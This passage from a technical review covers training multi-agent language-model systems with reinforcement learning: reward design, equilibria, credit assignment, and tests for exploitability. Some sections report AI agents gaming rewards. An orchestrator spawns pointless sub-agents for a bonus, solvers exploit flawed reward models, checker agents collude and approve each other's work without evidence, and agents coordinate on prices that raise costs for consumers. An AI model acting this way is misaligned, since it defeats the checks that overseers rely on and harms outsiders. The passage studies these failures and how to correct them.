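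The bias returns if a third behaviour does much worse than the other two, as may well happen early in training. Suppose that idle exchanges take two turns and are right 60% of the time, active exchanges take four turns and are right 65% of the time, and badly formatted ones are right 20% of the time. If just over half of all exchanges are badly formatted and the rest are evenly split, average accuracy is 40%. Dividing each behaviour's lead over that average by its number of turns gives 10 points for idle exchanges (20/2) and 6.25 for active ones (25/4), so the idle behaviour grows faster despite being less accurate. In this example the advantage reverses once average accuracy passes 55%, but by then the model may rarely produce active exchanges.

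The loss is therefore the best main explanation for the idle reasoner. It divides by the number of turns, which pushes an agent towards idleness. Idleness didn't earn more reward, since the trained team was no more accurate than the untrained one and much less accurate than the team with the full remedy. The shared reward only explains why the reasoner had little incentive to return to work.

The remedy tests this explanation only partly, because it combines three changes. It removes the division, adds a small bonus for messages that influence the next one, and lets the reasoner discard its earlier work and start again. The reasoner earns a bonus for restarting if ignoring the discarded work makes a correct final answer more likely, or a wrong one less likely. Zhang and colleagues removed one change at a time from the 7-billion-parameter version:

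| Version | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023en | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full remedy | 20.0 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 52.3 |
| Division by turns kept | 13.3 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 47.9 |
| No influence bonus | 13.3 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 45.3 |
| No restarts | 16.7 | 57.5 | 63.9 | 50.6 |

Keeping the division lowered every score, and dropping the influence bonus lowered them by at least as much. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the largest difference there is two problems. Correcting the loss evidently wasn't enough. The bonus gives the reasoner a reason to contribute that the shared reward lacks, but agents can exploit the bonus too, since a misleading message can influence the next one as much as a useful one.

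Across seven mathematics benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter ReMA team averaged 52.0%, a single model trained with GRPO averaged 55.1%, and the full remedy averaged 58.4%.

### Paying an orchestrator to delegate

In ReMA, the reasoner returned blank text although the reward gave it no credit for doing so. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which a model did pointless things because a bonus rewarded them. The model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, acts as an orchestrator, which splits a task into parts, creates sub-agents to work on them at the same time, and combines the results. Zhang calls it the clearest public example of trained orchestration, but treats the company's figures as reported rather than independently reproduced.

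The Kimi team trained only the orchestrator and used fixed earlier checkpoints as its sub-agents. They said they froze the sub-agents because training everything together was unstable and because it is hard to tell from a shared outcome which agent deserves credit. With the sub-agents frozen, training the orchestrator became a single-agent problem.

Even so, training could get stuck in what the report calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything itself. This is a local optimum. An orchestrator that delegates badly loses reward at first, so it may never practise enough to delegate well. The Kimi team therefore added two bonuses to the reward for the task:

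r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf scores the final result, r_parallel rewards creating sub-agents, and r_finish rewards subtasks that the sub-agents complete. r_finish became necessary because r_parallel can lead to what the report calls spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator could collect the bonus by creating many sub-agents without meaningfully dividing the task. This is reward hacking in the strict sense, and it can happen with only one learner.

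Rewarding completed subtasks makes the trick harder, but an orchestrator could still hand out trivial subtasks. The Kimi team dealt with this by reducing the bonus weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training. The bonuses encourage the orchestrator to try delegation early on, but by the end of training the reward depends only on the result.

They also limited the number of "critical steps" in an episode, which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent at each stage. Suppose a task needs twelve searches of five steps each. An orchestrator that does them all itself uses 60 critical steps. If it spends one step delegating three searches to each of four sub-agents, it uses 16. If it creates four sub-agents but gives all the work to one, it uses 61. Delegation therefore saves critical steps only when the sub-agents share the work.

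During training, accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together. On broad search tasks, according to the report, multiple agents achieved an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and completeness) of 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and answered up to 4.5 times as fast.

### Checkers that stop checking

Having a second agent check the first one's work is a common safeguard. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied how this safeguard fails, using a game devised by Xinrui Shi and colleagues. Two agents play ten episodes and remember all of them. In each episode, each agent solves its own task with tools, exchanges messages with the other, and then accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule is to accept work only after receiving its complete log. But the logs are typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long and each agent can send only about 1,000, so the rule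 requires both agents to reject every time.

The reward doesn't mention the log. Both agents earn 10 for each verdict that matches the true quality of the work. If the work is right with probability p, a verdict given without evidence earns on average

accept: 10p  and  reject: 10(1 − p)

Accepting earns a higher average reward whenever p is above one half. The base model, Qwen3.6-27B, solved 87% of its tasks, so accepting earned 8.7 on average and rejecting 1.3. An agent that followed the rule learned after most episodes that its verdict had been wrong.

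Luo and colleagues call it collusion when both agents accept without the log. But the agents don't need an agreement, or a threat of punishment like the one that sustains a cartel, because accepting is each agent's best choice whatever the other does.

Most of the evidence for this failure comes from in-context learning, where the weights stay fixed and agents' behaviour changes through their memory. Shi and colleagues found that agents began accepting each other's work without the log in 93.6% of interactions across ten models. No agent running the base model did this in the first episode, but all of them had done it by the sixth. The change usually began in the private notes agents wrote after each episode. Of 100 agents running Qwen3.6-27B, 98 wrote a note loosening the rule before they first broke it.

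The incentive alone doesn't determine whether agents collude. On the ten task sequences Luo and colleagues used for testing, Claude Opus 4.6 colluded in 82% of episodes and Gemma 4 31B in 14%, although both solved more than 85% of their tasks.

Reinforcement learning on the same reward should strengthen the habit, because the calculation is the same. Luo and colleagues did not test this prediction. They tested the base model, other released models and versions of their own method, but no model trained on the game's reward.

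### Paying for evidence

An obvious fix is to penalise the acceptance of bad work. Suppose a right verdict earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and accepting defective work costs a further λ. Luo and colleagues show that accepting without evidence still pays unless

λ > (4p − 2)/(1 − p)

The better the agents are at their tasks, the larger the penalty must be. It must exceed about 11 at p = 0.87 and 196 at p = 0.99. A very large penalty that is rarely applied makes training noisy.

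Luo and colleagues instead trained the model with a reward that depends on whether the log arrived:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Full log arrived, work correct | 1 | −1 |
| Full log arrived, work defective | −1 | 1 |
| No full log | −1 | 0 |

When the log is missing, rejecting is better by 1 for any p, but when the log arrives, a correct verdict scores higher than refusing to check. A program cuts the log into 50-character pieces and counts it as delivered if at least 99% of them appear in the messages. The agents still saw the old game reward as feedback during training, so they had to learn to follow the rule despite it.

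Training used GRPO on 192 interactions of six episodes each. On test interactions of ten episodes, collusion fell from 65.0% of episodes to 1.0%, while the agents' success at their own tasks barely changed, from 87.0% to 86.5%. Even with an untrained partner, the trained model accepted without the log in only 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained model in the same position. The prompts, memory and feedback were the same before and after training, so these results reflect changes to the weights.

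Under the new reward, an agent gains much more from waiting for the log than from reading it. An agent that accepts everything that comes with a log gets an average reward of 2p − 1, or 0.74 at p = 0.87, while one that reads logs perfectly gets 1. The test results suggest that this gap matters. The published percentages imply that, when agents could send complete logs, the trained agents accepted 15 of 28 pieces of defective work, compared with 18 of 26 for the base model. Some of those acceptances came without a full log, so careless reading doesn't explain them all.

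### Question writers and solvers

Several groups train a writer to pose questions and a solver to answer them, so that training needs no outside data. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) used one 3-billion-parameter Llama model for both roles. A reward model scores the answers. The solver is trained to raise this score, and the writer's reward is the negative of the solver's average score, which makes the game zero-sum.

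Kuba and colleagues intended the writer to find questions just beyond the solver's ability, but the reward favours any question on which the solver scores poorly. After 1,000 iterations, one sample question asked for instructions to build a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a 12-litre scuba tank. In some experiments, the game eventually degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense". The solver also exploited a flaw in one reward model by learning to answer most questions in Python code, whether or not code was useful.

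If a question writer is rewarded for lowering the solver's score, asking only nonsense can be the equilibrium. Suppose the solver can score 0.9 on sensible questions but at most 0.1 on nonsense. A writer that asks only nonsense holds the solver to 0.1. If it ever asked a sensible question, the solver could score more, so the writer asks only nonsense in every equilibrium. The solver only has to score at least 0.1 on sensible questions to keep the writer from gaining by switching to them. The pair can therefore have zero exploitability even though the solver has become bad at answering sensible questions.

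Kuba and colleagues added a quality score of up to seven points, which the starting model assigns to each question and answer. Both roles earn it, so the game is no longer zero-sum, and they report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. The score made little difference to the final result on a test of instruction following, where the version trained with it beat the starting model 40.6% of the time and the zero-sum version did so 40.1% of the time. The starting model would win a third of the time against itself, with the rest split between ties and losses.

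Other systems also move away from a purely zero-sum reward. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) compares several and notes that each choice of rewards introduces its own bias. In *J-Zero* (2026), the writer gets a higher reward when the solver scores low, but is also rewarded for varied and valid tasks.

Rewarding questions of medium difficulty rules out impossible ones, yet it leaves other useless equilibria. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained one model to insert bugs into real software and to repair them. The writer earns −1 for an invalid bug and −0.8 for a valid one that the solver always or never fixes. Otherwise it earns 1 − 1.8s, where s is the share of eight attempts that succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the writer's average reward for a valid bug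 is

1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

which is highest when p is about 0.26.

Wei and colleagues point out that a clever enough writer could reach this maximum without teaching the solver anything, by writing a test that passes at random about a quarter of the time. Neither would then gain by changing, since the solver couldn't improve its chances of passing and the writer would already have the maximum reward. Requiring tests to give the same result each time wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because a test could base its result on an arbitrary calculation from the text of the solver's code.

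In a less devious strategy, the writer could test only one narrow skill, such as multiplying long numbers, and add digits as the solver improves. The problems would stay at the ideal difficulty, but the solver would learn only that skill.

Wei and colleagues present these strategies as theory and don't report seeing them. Their self-play model improved by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software problems, and by 7.8 points on a harder test. The writer may have avoided the useless equilibria because it hardly responded to the solver's success rate. When Wei and colleagues rewarded the writer only for valid bugs, the solver did almost as well. They suggest that a success rate from eight attempts is too noisy to teach the writer what makes a good bug.

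The writer did degenerate in a simpler way when the prompt merely asked for a bug, defaulting to one-line changes that taught the solver little. Telling it to remove larger pieces of code or to undo past improvements worked better.

### Judges that change with the models they score

A model in training can learn to exploit the mistakes of a judge whose weights are fixed, as the answers in Python show. Zhang and colleagues may have met a similar problem when they had a fixed judge score each turn to stop the reasoning agent from idling. Training collapsed within 30 steps, and they attribute the collapse to reward hacking.

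The collapse could instead be another fault of the loss. Their formula adds the judge's score to the ratio of the text's new and old probabilities, the quantity that GRPO clips. If their program did the same, a high score would push the ratio past the upper limit. Texts with positive advantages would then produce no update, while texts with negative advantages would still become less likely.

Training the judge along with the solver might correct the judge's mistakes, but it removes the fixed standard. Suppose the judge earns 1 for agreeing with the solver's most common answer, and the solver earns 1 when the judge approves. Both then earn the full reward for any answer they settle on, right or wrong. This is the format-matching game again, with an equilibrium for every possible answer, and which one they reach depends largely on where they start.

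*J-Zero* develops a question writer, a solver and a judge together, but holds the judge fixed while the solver trains. This gives the solver a stable target within each phase, though the solver and judge can still change together from one phase to the next. Kuba and colleagues avoid drift in their quality score by always using the starting model to assign it.

Few studies have directly measured drift in jointly trained judges. The closest evidence comes from PROVE, where the checkers' standards loosened from episode to episode without any change in weights. PROVE also shows that when a judge and a worker share weights, training one can affect the other. When Luo and colleagues trained the model's messages, verdicts and notes but not its work on its own tasks, its success rate on those tasks fell from the base model's 85.8% to 80.8% after four updates. When they also trained the task work,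 with a separate reward for getting it right, the success rate was 86.7%.

### When better convergence makes things worse

The checking game satisfies the conditions for convergence unusually well. Both agents have the same reward, and without logs, the slope of its expected value in either agent's probability of accepting is

10(2p − 1)

At p = 0.87 this is 7.4, whatever either agent currently does. Gradient learners therefore reach full acceptance from every starting point, without cycling or getting stuck at a worse local optimum. If a developer disturbed the trained agents and resumed training, the agents would return to accepting everything, so they would pass the test for a stable equilibrium even though the safeguard was worthless.

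In the question-writing game, the methods that stop zero-sum learners from circling would lead them more reliably to nonsense. The divergence penalty helps in this game because its bias towards the starting model, which is a drawback in other zero-sum games, keeps the writer away from that unwanted equilibrium.

For example, suppose the starting model writes nonsense once in a million questions, and nonsense earns the writer 0.8 more than a sensible question. With penalty weight β, the odds of nonsense at the writer's best response are

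10⁻⁶ · exp(0.8/β)

The writer produces nonsense about 0.3% of the time with β = 0.1 and about 90% of the time with β = 0.05. A developer might make this modest reduction in the penalty to get closer to the true equilibrium, but it would ruin the training data.

The idle reasoner calls for the opposite treatment, a loss that follows the reward more closely, because its team earned less than a team in which both agents worked. For question writers, Wei and colleagues recommend stopping training well before convergence, basing the questions on real code or documents, keeping the writer close to its original instructions, and limiting self-play.

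## Can rewards be designed so that independent learners reach the intended outcome?

Designers can sometimes set rewards so that independent learners reach the intended outcome. A designer who sets every agent's reward can often make the intended behaviour an equilibrium, and in some games the only one. The two best-understood methods, difference rewards and potential-based shaping, mainly make learning faster or less noisy, and they can leave poor equilibria in place. Other incentives can remove those equilibria, but experiments with language models have so far produced modest or mixed results.

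The intended behaviour must be an equilibrium under the designer's rewards. In the contribute-or-hold-back game, mutual contribution is not. The intended behaviour should preferably also be the only equilibrium, because otherwise a planner and solver can settle on boilerplate. Finally, learning has to reach it from wherever the models start. *Coordinating the Crowd* (2019) treats reward design as an optimisation problem, in which a designer adjusts the agents' rewards to get the best outcome after the agents' behaviour has settled. For language models, each trial adjustment would probably take a full training run.

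### Difference rewards

A difference reward pays each agent for what the team gains from its action. Let G(a) be the team's objective when the agents take the joint action a, and let cᵢ be a default action for agent i, such as doing nothing. Agent i's reward is

Dᵢ(a) = G(a) − G(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

The second term doesn't depend on agent i's action, so if agent i alone changes its action, Dᵢ changes by exactly as much as G. G is therefore an exact potential, and the convergence results for potential games apply.

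In the contribute-or-hold-back game, the totals are 10 if both agents contribute, 7 if one does and 0 if neither does. With holding back as the default, the difference rewards are:

| | Solver contributes | Solver holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Planner contributes** | 3, 3 | 7, 0 |
| **Planner holds back** | 0, 7 | 0, 0 |

An idle agent now earns nothing, whereas under the original rewards it earned 6 if its partner contributed. Contributing is better whatever the partner does, so mutual contribution is the only equilibrium.

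Rewarding both agents with the full total would create the same incentives, since contributing would still raise each agent's reward by 3 or 7, but difference rewards give a clearer signal. The earlier solver, for example, copies the planner's answers, although real work would raise accuracy from 75% to 78%. Suppose the work corrects the planner on 5% of problems and spoils a right answer on 2%. With the shared reward, a developer who tested the two behaviours on separate random problems would need about 1,600 problems for each for the gap in average reward to be twice its standard error. The difference reward is zero whenever the solver's work changes nothing, so about 300 problems would be enough.

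The boilerplate equilibrium remains, however, because as long as the solver ignores the plan, a real plan and an empty one both earn a difference reward of zero. The planner therefore still has no incentive to improve.

### Estimating what would have happened

In a simple simulator, a program can set one agent's action to the default and recalculate the score. But in a team of language models, one message affects everything written after it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, gives two options: rerun the environment or approximate the counterfactual result with a model. Zhang notes that the counterfactual requires more computation as the exchange gets longer and the number of messages grows.

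*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of counterfactual credit that needs little computation. It uses two agents, a Thinker that writes reasoning and a Solver that writes the answer. The Thinker's reward is the pair's score minus the Solver's score when it answers alone. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so the Solver's reward combines the pair's score with its solo score.

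They argue that shared rewards encourage free-riding, and that their method discourages it because a redundant Thinker earns zero. But they also prove that subtracting the solo score doesn't change the Thinker's average update, as long as that score doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. Any benefit must then come from less noisy updates, and even that isn't certain, because their proof compares subtracting the solo score with subtracting nothing, while GRPO already subtracts the group's mean.

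With GRPO, the counterfactual method beat a shared reward on MATH500 for all four models tested, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. On AMC23, which has only 40 problems, one model gained 10 points and another lost 12.5. These results come from single runs, and the counterfactual method used extra computation.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trace Is the State* that removing an agent altogether leaves the other agents reading an empty message, which they would rarely see in practice. This distorts the estimate, and repeating the run doesn't remove the distortion. The distortion is the same for every message the agent could have written at that point, so it doesn't affect how those messages rank, but it makes comparisons between agents unreliable.

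C3 replaces a message with several alternatives sampled at the same point, lets the rest of the team finish from each, and compares the results. The comparison is exact, apart from sampling noise, if the record of the exchange contains everything the later agents depend on. A tool with unrecorded memory would break that condition.

With two agents, C3 needn't use more compute than ordinary sampling. It writes two plans and four answers to each, for a total of 10 messages, while eight separate runs would produce 16. Over five training runs with short answers, C3 reached 82.8% on MATH500, compared with 74.5% for MAGRPO. C3 has more difficulty with longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the repeated runs into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the first agent's messages similarly. The rank correlation was 0.64 for a two-agent chain but 0.01 for a ten-agent chain, because the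 first agent's wording barely affected the final result in the longer chain.

### Potential-based shaping

Shaping adds rewards for progress, such as a bonus for getting closer to a goal. The potential-based form uses a function Ψ that gives each state a number, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s)

when the state changes from s to s′. (Ψ is unrelated to the potential of a potential game.) Over an episode, the value added on entering each state cancels the value subtracted on leaving it. If Ψ is zero at the end of the episode, the discounted sum is

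F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = −Ψ(s₀)

Potential-based reward shaping changes each agent's total reward by an amount that depends only on the starting state, not on what any agent does, so no deviation becomes more or less profitable. Devlin and Kudenko proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that the Nash equilibria therefore stay the same. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) adds a converse, that any other form of shaping can change the equilibria of some game.

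Shaping can still change which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko proved that, for agents that keep a table of estimated action values, shaping has the same effect as changing the starting estimates. Suppose two hunters must first walk towards a stag or a hare. If Ψ is high beside the stag, both walk there first, find that the hunt brings a high reward, and continue. If Ψ is high beside the hare, both may settle for the hare. *Coordinating the Crowd* warns that a fixed shaping function can lead to a worse equilibrium in this way, and proposes choosing the function according to the equilibrium it leads to.

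This kind of shaping may have no effect under GRPO. If the method scores complete attempts at the same prompt, shaping adds the same −Ψ(s₀) to every attempt's reward, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. Shaping can make a difference only if the method assigns credit turn by turn or trains a critic.

### Shaping that changes during training

Early proofs assumed that Ψ stays fixed. Devlin and Kudenko set out to address this limitation in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012). Devlin and Kudenko's extension covers agents that learn only from fresh experience, according to *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues, 2026), which studied agents that also learn from old experience.

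A language model turned an operator's instruction, such as "avoid collisions", into weights on five features of the state, and the weighted sum served as Ψ. The learners were small networks trained with QMIX, a method that combines the agents' value estimates into one for the team. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over five runs:

| Task | No shaping | New weights every episode | Smoothed weights |
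|---|---|---|---|
| Covering landmarks | 74.4 | 15.2 | 86.7 |
| Collecting food together | 0.1 | 95.0 | 95.9 |
| Small StarCraft battle | 98.8 | 96.4 | 99.9 |

Freezing the weights for long phases worked about as well as smoothing them. In the food task, agents almost never found the reward without shaping, so even unstable shaping helped.

The collapse in the landmark task probably came from reusing old episodes in training. The weights changed only between episodes, so the shaping terms still cancelled within each one. But QMIX learned from a store of up to 5,000 past episodes, whose rewards were computed with many different weights. The value added on entering a state and the value subtracted on leaving it could come from different functions and fail to cancel. Keddouri and colleagues list this among several causes but didn't measure them separately. With a simpler way of combining the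 value estimates, success fell only from 80.0% to 75.2%. GRPO usually collects new attempts for each update, so it should be less vulnerable to this problem.

### Rewards for persuading and correcting partners

*MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses incentives that can change the equilibria. Small language models answer a question separately, read one another's answers, and revise their own over two or three turns. A majority vote decides the result. After each turn, another trained model, the verifier, estimates the probability that each answer is right. It classifies about nine in ten answers correctly.

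An agent's reward combines the score of its current answer with later scores. In one version, it includes the later scores of all the agents, so helping a partner pays. The training details refer to a version that counts only the agent's own scores. Park and colleagues add four incentives:

| Event | Incentive |
|---|---|
| Agent switches to a right answer that most others already gave | α₁ |
| Agent switches to a right answer although most others are wrong | α₀ |
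| Most others switch to a right answer after the agent gave a right one | β₁ |
| Most others switch to a right answer after the agent gave a wrong one | β₀ |

An agent that switches from right to wrong loses the same amount. β₀ is meant to reward wrong answers that contain useful ideas, but an agent has to give a wrong answer to receive it. The tested value of β₀ was 2, which exceeds the verifier's maximum score of 1.

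The incentives had small effects. When most other agents were right, setting α₁ to 2 raised the net rate of switching to the right answer from 17.6% to 19.2%. The rate rose because agents abandoned right answers less often, even though they also corrected wrong ones slightly less often. The published rates show no gain from α₀, and the β incentives changed the net rates by less than 0.3 percentage points.

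Training as a whole helped more. In one test, three agents trained on a language inference task discussed school mathematics problems. Their accuracy rose from 67.7% in the first turn to 72.0% in the third, while the accuracy of untrained agents fell from 67.7% to 64.0%. Training didn't improve the models' accuracy when they answered alone, so they must have learned to use the discussion. However, the prompts included the verifier's score for every earlier answer, so the agents may have learned to follow the scores as much as to weigh each other's arguments.

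They also exploited the verifier by writing very short answers, repeating tokens and adding text after the final answer. Park and colleagues penalized each of these behaviors.

The claim that developers should train all the agents, not just one, rests on a small theoretical game with two turns. An agent earns 0.6 per turn by working alone and 0.3 by collaborating, but if both agents collaborate in the first turn, each earns 1 in the second. Over both turns, two agents that collaborate earn 1.3 each, an agent that collaborates when its partner does not earns 0.9, and an agent that always works alone earns 1.2. This is a stag hunt, in which collaborating is worthwhile only if the partner also collaborates at least 75% of the time.

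In versions with 10 or 20 turns, when a partner collaborated at random 50% to 70% of the time, an agent's best response was usually to avoid collaboration. Two agents at a joint equilibrium collaborated much more. But Park and colleagues calculated that equilibrium by working backwards from the last turn, without learning, and they didn't compare training one language model with training all of them.

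Their analysis is more useful for estimating how large the incentive must be. If agents follow an equilibrium with an entropy bonus as the bonus fades to zero, they end up collaborating when the reward for joint success exceeds 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.2. Raising that reward from 1 to just above 1.2 would make collaboration risk-dominant.

### Penalties for exploitability, collusion and harm to outsiders

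Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, propose an objective, SEPO, that subtracts three penalties from an agent's payoff u:

J = u − λₑe − λ_c c − λₓx

Here e measures how much adversarial opponents earn beyond a fair payoff, c measures harmful coordination with a collusive partner, and x measures harm outside the pair, such as waste or failed negotiations. Because e covers only a few scripted opponents, it can be zero even if other opponents could exploit the agent.

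They first trained Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B to imitate expert play, then used GRPO against fixed scripted opponents. No two models learned together. The games were a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a sealed-bid auction, negotiations over one item or several, and Kuhn poker. The table shows e for the original model, the imitation-trained model and the best SEPO checkpoint, in that order. Lower is better:

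| Game | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.70, 0.83, 0.70 | 5.00, 3.13, 1.25 |
| Auction | 0.15, 0.00, 0.02 | 0.04, 0.25, 0.13 |
| Negotiation, one item | 0.00, 3.00, 2.00 | 1.50, 2.00, 0.00 |
| Negotiation, several items | 0.06, 6.03, 0.14 | 0.78, 1.72, 2.03 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.21, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.71, 0.35, 0.00 |

Compared with the original models, SEPO lowered e in five of the ten cases, left it unchanged in one and raised it in four. Its best result was for Gemma in the multi-item negotiation, where Gemma's payoff rose from 6.04 to 10.93 while e stayed low. In poker, Qwen's e did not stay at zero and was 0.85 by the end of training, worse than before any training.

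Arumugam and colleagues conclude that SEPO converges if the game has an equilibrium the model can learn and the original model doesn't already play close to it. The second condition fits Gemma's negotiation over one item, where training could only do harm. Their example for the first condition is the auction, which they describe as having no equilibrium against a bidder that always bids 3. But there is always a best response to a fixed bidder. In this auction, it is to bid 3 when the item is worth 4 and less than 3 when it is worth 2.

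It is also unclear whether the penalties had any effect. The published algorithm calculates one penalty for each training opponent and subtracts it from every rollout's reward, so GRPO's mean subtraction cancels it. Arumugam and colleagues recognise this problem and describe recalculating e for each rollout against a newly drawn opponent. If they used separate games for this, though, the penalty still wouldn't depend on the agent's actions in the rollout being scored. By the reasoning in Li and colleagues' proof, it would add noise without changing the average update. The improvements could then have come from training on payoffs alone, and the paper reports no payoff-only version for comparison.

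### Giving every agent the sum of rewards

A simpler approach is to give every agent the sum of all the agents' rewards, which removes the conflict between them. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, the sums are 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does, so each agent does best by cooperating. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) describes the result as a different game, with mutual cooperation as its only equilibrium.

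Rewarding each agent with the sum of all agents' payoffs doesn't always leave a single equilibrium. In the stag hunt, the sum is 8 if both agents hunt stag, 6 if both hunt hare and 3 if one hunts each, so both hunting hare is still an equilibrium. The sum also becomes a noisier signal as the number of agents grows, because more of it depends on what the others did. Difference rewards calculated from the sum can reduce that noise.

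Training agents on the sum of their rewards normally requires one owner to control all of them. Suppose that two companies each choose whether to train their agent on the sum or on its own reward, and that the agents then play the prisoner's dilemma once. If both companies choose the sum, each earns 3. If only one does, it earns 0 and the other earns 5. If neither does, each earns 1. The choice of reward is therefore itself a prisoner's dilemma, the same problem that the sum was supposed to remove.

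Even when all the agents have one owner, training them on the sum of their rewards can make them easy for selfish outsiders to exploit, as the cooperators in Trust-and-Split were. Park and colleagues warn that agents trained to collaborate might also help malicious agents.

People outside the group are not protected either, because the sum leaves out their losses. Two competing sellers trained on the sum, for example, would learn to charge the monopoly price. Arumugam and colleagues describe two procurement agents that learn to split prices in a way that benefits both owners and raises costs for consumers. If each owner gains 2 and consumers lose 6, the agents' sum rises by 4 but total welfare falls by 2. A penalty for the consumers' loss would make the arrangement unprofitable only if the designer weighted each unit of that loss more than two thirds as heavily as a unit of the owners' gains.

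## Have the training reports shown that their agents reached an equilibrium?

Most training reports have not shown this. Reports on jointly trained language models usually show that rewards or test scores rose and then levelled off, which happens at an equilibrium but also in several other situations. The direct test is to freeze every agent except one and see whether that one can learn to get a higher reward. Piche and colleagues ran a version of this test on agents trained with Advantage Alignment. Tran and Yu ran a narrower version in their pricing study, using forced price cuts.

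### Why a flat reward curve proves little

At an equilibrium, rewards level off because no agent can gain by changing alone. They also level off in these cases:

- The agents are cycling with a constant average payoff, as in zero-sum self-play, where the two players' rewards always average zero. Averaging over runs can hide cycles too, because runs at different points in the cycle cancel out. Liu and colleagues smoothed their return curves and averaged them over five runs, so fast cycles could have disappeared.
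- Exploration has run out. Suppose a solver would do better by checking its work, but does so in only one answer in a million. A run of 300 updates with 64 answers each has about a 2% chance of sampling even one such answer.
- The gradient has vanished. Because GRPO gets no gradient from groups with identical rewards, learning nearly stops once a pair almost always succeeds, even though some answers are still wrong. A schedule that lowers the learning rate to zero also flattens the curve.

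Policies that have stopped changing may not be at an equilibrium either. Savcı measured exploitability near 0.1 in the larger one-step games where GARIP's pull had made the policies stop changing too early. Without the pull, the same learning rule reduced exploitability to about 0.0000001.

Smooth gradients are also weak evidence of equilibrium. Feng and colleagues judged stability by training accuracy and the size of each agent's gradient. By their formula, once each agent has its own reward scale, the typical size of one text's contribution to the gradient depends mainly on how sensitive the model's probabilities are to its weights, so it is a poor measure of how much reward the agent could still gain.

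### Retraining one agent at a time

A better test looks for a profitable deviation:

1. Save the final policies and measure each agent's average reward on new tasks. Use the reward from training, including any divergence penalty if the claim is about an equilibrium of that combined objective.
2. Freeze all the agents except one. If the agents share weights, give the one under test its own copy, so that training it doesn't change its partners.
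3. Retrain that agent from several starting points, such as its final weights, the original model, and a copy that has first learned a different style of work.
4. Choose the best result on one set of tasks, measure its reward on another set, and subtract the agent's original reward. Without the second set, a lucky run could look like a real gain.
5. Restore the agent and repeat the procedure for each of the others.

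The sum of the true gains is a lower bound on exploitability.

Learning is easier when the partners are frozen, because the environment stays stable. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a small network was enough to learn a response to a frozen copy of Solly, an agent that had learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by self-play. The researchers trained a separate responder for each seat and repeated the test on checkpoints from different stages of Solly's training. Responders averaged about 1.0 per round against an early checkpoint and less against later ones.

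A strong record against other agents is no substitute for this test. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) took the model with the highest Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, from each of several two-player training methods. It then froze each model and trained a new opponent against it until the opponent's training converged. Against the best model trained with independent PPO, new opponents succeeded 96% of the time on one side of the game and 91% on the other. (To turn a success rate into a gain, one has to subtract the success rate of the agent that the new opponent replaced.)

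If changing an agent's policy produces a gain clearly larger than the sampling error, the claim of equilibrium is false, though a very small gain is still compatible with an approximate equilibrium. Finding no gain proves much less, because there may be better policies that the search could not reach.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner and a solver finish joint training with an accuracy of 70.0%. A researcher retrains each of them from three starting points and tests every result on 5,000 new problems:

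| Agent retrained | From its final weights | From the original model | From a copy taught to check its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 70.4% | 69.1% | 74.0% |
| Planner | 70.3% | 68.5% | 70.6% |

The difference between two such accuracies has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. The solver's gain of 4.0 points is therefore real, which means the pair was not at an equilibrium. If a right answer earns 1, exploitability is at least about 0.04. But if the researcher had retrained the solver only from its final weights, the gain of 0.4 points would have been too small to distinguish from noise. The jointly trained solver almost never checks its work, so further training from those weights has almost no checking to reinforce.

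The largest gain found for the planner is 0.6 points, which is also within the noise. The planner may be playing a best response, or the three searches may have missed a better policy. Even a true gain of two points could have gone undetected.

The length of the search also matters. Piche and colleagues' learner needed about 150 steps to begin exploiting GPT-5 nano, so a test that stopped at 100 would have found no exploitation.

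Results such as Solly's are ambiguous for a similar reason. The falling scores could mean that Solly had fewer weaknesses or that its weaknesses were harder for this method to find. The high score against the early checkpoint at least shows that the method could find large weaknesses. Researchers can test such a method more directly by planting a known flaw in a frozen agent and seeing whether the method finds it.

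### A small gain that retraining could miss

Piche and colleagues' test required little compute. Training an Advantage Alignment agent on Trust-and-Split took about 48 hours on one graphics processor, and training a new learner against the frozen agent took about 12. They ran the test with eight seeds, and the learners ended up cooperating.

The experiment tested whether a learner could take advantage of the frozen agent. A test for equilibrium would instead compare the learner's reward with what the frozen agent earned against a copy of itself. It would do this separately for each seed, since two of the eight agents ended up greedy.

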